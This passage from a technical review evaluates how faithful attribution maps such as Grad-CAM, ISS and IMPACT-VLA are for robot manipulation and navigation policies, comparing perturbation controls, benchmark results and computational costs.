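Another reply is to make the edit less strange: *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing a patch's token with the average visual token from the training data. But an average can still be unlike any real token. If half of all tokens are (1, −1) and the other half are (−1, 1), their average is (0, 0), which the network has never received. Replacing the towel's tokens may also leave information about the towel in neighbouring tokens, if a vision encoder has already mixed information between them.

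Inpainting, which BYOVLA used to remove objects, is another option. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) lists generative inpainting among the ways to keep an edited image close to the training data, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for this general kind of edit. Inpainting also suits the engineer's question, because without the towel the image would show a bare counter, not a grey rectangle. However, it can leave artefacts, which affected some of the robot experiments described earlier. In a simulator, an experimenter can avoid them by removing the towel and rendering the scene again, much as Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks.

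A random-region control measures how much the unnatural edit itself disturbs the policy's action. If covering the towel shifts the action by 4 mm and covering an equally large piece of counter shifts it by 3 mm, most of the 4 mm may be unrelated to the towel.

Comparing a map with a random control can change the verdict on it. *AgroVisNet* (2026) applied Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ to a classifier of leaf diseases. Their deletion scores were 0.356 and 0.340, where lower is better, so both did worse than removing pixels at random, which scored 0.225. The paper's explanation is that the leaf fills most of the photograph, so the classifier can still find signs of disease after a compact region is removed. Both maps beat the random control on insertion.

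The comparison also shows why a control needs the same shape as the region it is compared with. Gaps scattered across a leaf can disturb a classifier more than a compact gap with the same number of pixels does. A fair control for a towel-shaped mask is the same mask moved elsewhere in the image.

Experimenters can also repeat the test with several fills, such as blurring, inpainting and a flat colour. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) cites earlier work that found very low agreement between evaluation strategies that skip retraining. If the towel ranks above the knife with every fill, the ranking is less likely to come from one kind of artefact.

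### Random masks on π0.5

Zhang and colleagues adapted RISE to robot policies. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) measures how much the action changes when they blur random parts of the camera images. They tested it on π0.5 with a front, an overhead and a wrist camera.

The procedure draws 100 random masks on a coarse 7-by-7 grid and enlarges them to the size of the image. For each mask, it blurs the regions that the mask hides, runs the policy and computes the squared distance between the new action $\hat a_k$ and the original action $a^*$. Let $m_k(x)$ be 1 where mask $k$ keeps location $x$ and 0 where it blurs it. With $N$ masks and a probability $p$ of keeping a location, the score is

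$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(1-m_k(x)\right)\left\lVert\hat a_k-a^*\right\rVert^2$$

This is the average squared change in the action over the masks that hide $x$. Zhang and colleagues use average tokens in their theoretical definition of ISS but blur in their experiments, so the average tokens did not protect these results from the out-of-distribution objection. They set $p$ to 0.3, which by this formula blurs about 70% of each image, but elsewhere they call $p$ the masking ratio, which would mean 30%. The difference matters because an image that is 70% blurred is much further from the policy's training images than one that is 30% blurred.

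The score of a region also includes the effects of whatever else the masks hide. Suppose that hiding the carrot adds 10 mm² to the squared change, hiding the towel adds 4 mm² and hiding a piece of wall adds nothing. If each mask hides each region with a probability of 70%, the expected scores are:

| Region | Own effect | ISS | ISS minus the average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 10 | 12.8 | 3.0 |
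| Towel | 4 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| Wall | 0 | 9.8 | 0 |

The ranking is correct, but the wall scores 9.8 without having any effect. Only differences between scores are informative, and these are noisy. Among 100 masks, the number that hide the wall varies by about 5 either side of 70. The formula divides by the expected number, not the actual one, so this variation alone moves the wall's score by about 0.6, half the gap between the wall and the towel. Dividing by the actual number would remove that part of the noise, but Zhang and colleagues kept the expected number because it makes the estimate unbiased.

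The Nuisance Mass Ratio is meant to connect the scores with performance. It is the share of the top 10% of the ISS map that lies on regions irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distractors. The robot, task objects and surfaces like the table do not count as irrelevant.

They compared this share with π0.5's success rate on 41 simulated tasks, each with 25 trials for each of five random seeds. The correlation was −0.77, so the policy tended to fail more often on tasks where irrelevant regions held more of the map's highest values. The 10% cutoff gave the strongest correlation of the five they tried, so −0.77 slightly overstates the relationship.

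The number of independent observations is closer to 41 than to 205, the number of points plotted, because most tasks had nearly the same success rate with every seed. With 41 observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to −0.87, so the relationship is still clear.

Its cause is harder to establish. Eighteen of the tasks appeared in the training data and had an average success rate of 59%, while the other 23 were new to the policy and averaged 24%. An unfamiliar task could both lower the success rate and make the policy more sensitive to blurred backgrounds, without the backgrounds causing the failures. A correlation within the familiar tasks alone would be stronger evidence, as would an experiment in which removing the irrelevant regions raised the success rate.

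Zhang and colleagues compared ISS with attention weights and with the length of each token's vector, but not with Grad-CAM or any other gradient method. The attention weights came from the last layer of the vision encoder, before π0.5 combines the image with the instruction, so they provide little evidence about cross-attention.

The comparison altered irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes and measured whether the map changed more when the action changed more. The correlations were:

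| Alteration | ISS | Attention | Token length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Geometry | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Blurred patches | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

ISS had an advantage because it is an average of changes in the action. In the last row, the alteration used the same kind of random blurred mask as the method. A map can also score well on this test by changing at the right time, even if it marks the wrong place. A deletion test restricted to the irrelevant objects would answer the engineer's question more directly.

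### Masking what a navigation map highlights

Yao and colleagues did compare their gradient-weighted attention maps for navigation policies with Grad-CAM. These policies guide a robot through a building from a written route and choose among discrete actions such as turning left. The test masks the regions that a map highlights and measures the rise in the negative log-likelihood of the action that the policy had chosen. It then subtracts the average rise from $R$ random masks:

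$$\Delta=\log\frac{q(a^*)}{q_{\text{map}}(a^*)}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\frac{q(a^*)}{q_r(a^*)}$$

Here $q(a^*)$ is the probability of the chosen action for the original image, and the other two probabilities come from the masked images. If masking the highlighted region lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, and a random mask lowers it from 0.8 to 0.7, the two terms are 0.69 and 0.13, and the score is their difference, 0.56. A map that does no better than chance scores about zero.

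On the policy NaVILA, with two sets of written routes called R2R and RxR, the results as percentages were:

| Method | R2R | RxR |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 31.98 | 28.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.66 | 27.83 |
| TAM | 14.92 | 23.32 |
| DEX-AR | 14.54 | 21.13 |

TAM and DEX-AR are methods for explaining text that vision-language models generate. Grad-CAM beat both, and all four methods did better than random masking. These results are good evidence that a Grad-CAM map can contain information about what a policy's decision depends on. They don't show how much the map leaves out, because a map can score well by highlighting just one important region.

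The new method's lead over Grad-CAM was large on R2R and almost disappeared on RxR. In tests of its separate parts on R2R, the basic combination of attention and gradients scored 26.61, 9 points above Grad-CAM. Giving more weight to the current stage of the route and filtering out isolated bright spots added the other 5 points of the lead, mostly through the filter. The filter makes the highlighted regions more compact without measuring anything new about what the policy depends on. If the random masks were more scattered than these regions, compactness alone could affect the comparison.

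Yao and colleagues also report an overall score that combines this result with precision, a measure of how well the map covers things mentioned in the instruction, so the score mixes faithfulness with plausibility. On RxR, the new method scored less than a point higher than Grad-CAM on faithfulness but 14 points higher on precision, which gave it an overall lead of almost 6 points.

### Running the task to the end

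ISS, the navigation test and BYOVLA's probe all measure how an edit changes the policy's next output. On a robot, that output moves the arm, which changes the next camera image and therefore the next action. For example, a towel might shift every movement 1 mm to the left without the policy ever correcting the error. After 20 movements, the gripper would be 20 mm off and miss the carrot. A knife might shift the first movement by 5 mm, but the policy would correct the error after the next image. A test of the first action would rank the knife above the towel, although only the towel causes a failure.

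*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measured how much this matters for OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks. It removed whole inputs for part of a task, rather than regions of an image. The method splits a successful run into three to six phases at the points where the robot's movement changes. Each phase has four inputs: an external camera, a wrist camera, the robot's own joint and gripper readings, and the instruction. A block is one input in one phase, such as "wrist camera in phase 2", so a task with five phases has 20 blocks.

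To remove a camera block, the method replaces the images in that phase with the average image from the task suite. It then runs the policy from the start to the end of the task, with new camera images at every step, and records whether the robot succeeds. The score of a block $b$ is the average gain in success from restoring it, over $L=128$ random orders of restoring the blocks:

$$\hat\phi_b=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[V\left(P_\ell\cup\{b\}\right)-V\left(P_\ell\right)\right]$$

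$P_\ell$ is the set of blocks before $b$ in order $\ell$, and $V$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. This estimates the Shapley value of $b$.

Kim and Park then tested several rankings by removing the top one to five blocks, or by keeping only those blocks. Their deletion score measures the loss of success and their insertion score the recovery, so higher is better for both:

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
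|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Remove one block and run the whole task | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The ranking based on immediate changes was much better than chance but clearly worse than IMPACT-VLA on both scores. A single-step probe is therefore reasonable for finding strong influences, but a small reading doesn't prove that an object is harmless. The insertion scores are low for every method because the policy rarely succeeds with five blocks or fewer.

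The second row is the most useful for an engineer whose scene has a few distractors. Removing one block at a time and running the whole task gave a deletion score that was not clearly worse than that of the Shapley estimate, which takes much more computation. The same approach would work for objects. An engineer could run the task several times with and without the towel and compare the success rates. Kim and Park did not test image regions, so it is still unknown how badly single-step tests rank objects on a counter.

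In their results, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the Object suite, the wrist camera mattered more early on and the external camera more towards the end. A probe run only on the first image could therefore miss a distractor that starts to matter when the gripper approaches the plate.

An input can also become more important after another fails. Among pairs of blocks that seemed to substitute for each other, the later block's contribution to success rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier one was missing. Kim and Park selected the pairs for this pattern, so part of the rise is a selection effect. The pattern persisted when they retested the strongest examples on new runs, though less consistently across pairs.

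Repeating the attribution with grey images, blur and noise in place of the average images partly answers the out-of-distribution objection. The rankings from the four fills correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, and their top three blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%. But all four fills are unnatural, so their agreement can't rule out that the policy is reacting to the loss of a camera's normal image, whatever replaces it.

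### An audit of eight navigation models

In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) carried out the broadest comparison of attribution and intervention. They collected 7,228 situations in which a written route mentions one physical landmark, such as a black chair, and outlined the landmark in the camera images. They then tested eight navigation models with three kinds of map, which used the attention from action-related tokens to image tokens, the absolute gradients of those attention weights, and the product of the two. The product is close to Grad-CAM but discards the sign of the gradient. The calculation differed slightly for one of the models.

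Sun and colleagues counted a map as locating the landmark if the landmark's outline contained more of the map's total score than at least about 95% of same-shaped outlines elsewhere in the image. They also compared the model's action with a reference route to judge whether it was acceptable. If a model needs the landmark to choose its action, its maps should locate the landmark more often when the action is acceptable.

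The answer depended on the kind of map. This table shows how often each map located the landmark and the difference in that rate between acceptable and unacceptable actions, in percentage points:

| Map | OmniVLA, current image: located | Difference | Uni-NaVid, earlier images: located | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 51.7% | +2.6 | 47.1% | −3.9 |
| Gradient | 13.8% | −2.0 | 34.4% | +1.4 |
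| Attention × gradient | 51.4% | +2.1 | 47.7% | −3.0 |

Attention alone suggests that OmniVLA often attends to the landmark, while gradients alone suggest that it rarely does. In both models, multiplying attention by gradients gave results much like those from attention alone. Sun and colleagues made 60 comparisons across all the models, maps and combinations of current and earlier images. Only two gave statistical support for the maps locating the landmark more often when the actions were acceptable.

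This doesn't prove the other maps were wrong. A model can choose the right action from the shape of a corridor without using the chair, and a faithful map would then leave the chair dark. To test whether the models used the landmarks, Sun and colleagues filled the landmark's outline with the average colour of the rest of the image and measured the change in the output, then repeated this with an identical outline elsewhere. Subtracting the second change from the first removes much of the effect of adding a flat patch.

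Filling the entire image changed the output on average in all 23 configurations tested, so all the models used their cameras. The landmark had a clearly larger average effect than the control patch in only six. Without the control, an experimenter could easily have mistaken general sensitivity to the image for use of the landmark.

The audit's most direct evidence about faithfulness comes from comparing the two tests case by case. A faithful map should favour the landmark most strongly in the cases where editing the landmark has the largest extra effect. The correlation between the product map's preference for the landmark and that extra effect was positive in all 23 configurations but weak, ranging from 0.016 to 0.182 with a median of 0.047.

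The correlations may be low partly because of how the images were edited. A flat patch in the shape of a chair still shows where the chair is, and the control patch sometimes covers something important. Taking absolute gradients also prevents contributions of opposite sign from cancelling, so a map that kept the signs might do better. But an engineer could not use correlations this low to predict which landmarks affect a model's output. The maps in this test also use attention from action-related tokens, which avoids one reason a map based on instruction tokens might miss a region.

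### The cost of each test

The cost of a Grad-CAM map doesn't depend on how many regions the image contains, whereas perturbation methods need more runs as the number of regions or masks grows:

| Method | Runs for one map or ranking |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward pass and 1 backward pass |
| One region at a time, for 5 objects | 6 forward passes |
| ISS with 100 masks | 101 forward passes |
| Greedy search over 49 regions | 1,225 evaluations |
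| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes |
| IMPACT-VLA with 20 blocks | 2,688 complete runs of the task |

A policy with random outputs needs several samples per image, which multiplies the figures in the first four rows. Grad-CAM, however, needs access to the network's internals. For example, Yao and colleagues had to keep the gradients of every attention weight they used when they ran their models.

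Greedy search ranks regions by testing each one, keeping the best, and then testing each of the others together with it. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards unpromising regions early, so the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than its square. The paper reports almost the same faithfulness as the full search.

Zhang and colleagues timed ISS on π0.5. An ordinary prediction took 0.079 seconds and an ISS map took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long, even though the graphics card processed the masks in batches. Their robot needs a new prediction every 0.4 seconds, so ISS is too slow to use while the robot is moving. To save time on recordings, they compute maps only at intervals and interpolate between them.

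The difference matters mainly for long recordings. For a single scene with five distractors, the six predictions take about half a second at that speed. For 10,000 camera frames, ISS would take more than 14 hours at full temporal resolution, while Grad-CAM would take about 40 minutes if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

Combining gradient maps with maps made by editing regions can recover some of the lost faithfulness. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* compared both kinds of map and their combination on models that outline objects. Editing regions gave the best deletion scores, while one of the gradient methods was the fastest and most stable. The combination beat the gradient maps on deletion in every completed run, but the edits took up most of its computing time.

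Checking a Grad-CAM map with a deletion curve requires extra forward passes, so testing every map would cancel the time saved by using Grad-CAM. The engineer saves time only if the result from a few dozen frames holds for the thousands that remain, and new objects, lighting or tasks could each invalidate that result. As a quick precaution, the engineer can draw a few frames at random from the rest of the recording, blur the objects that the map ranks lowest, and see whether the action changes.
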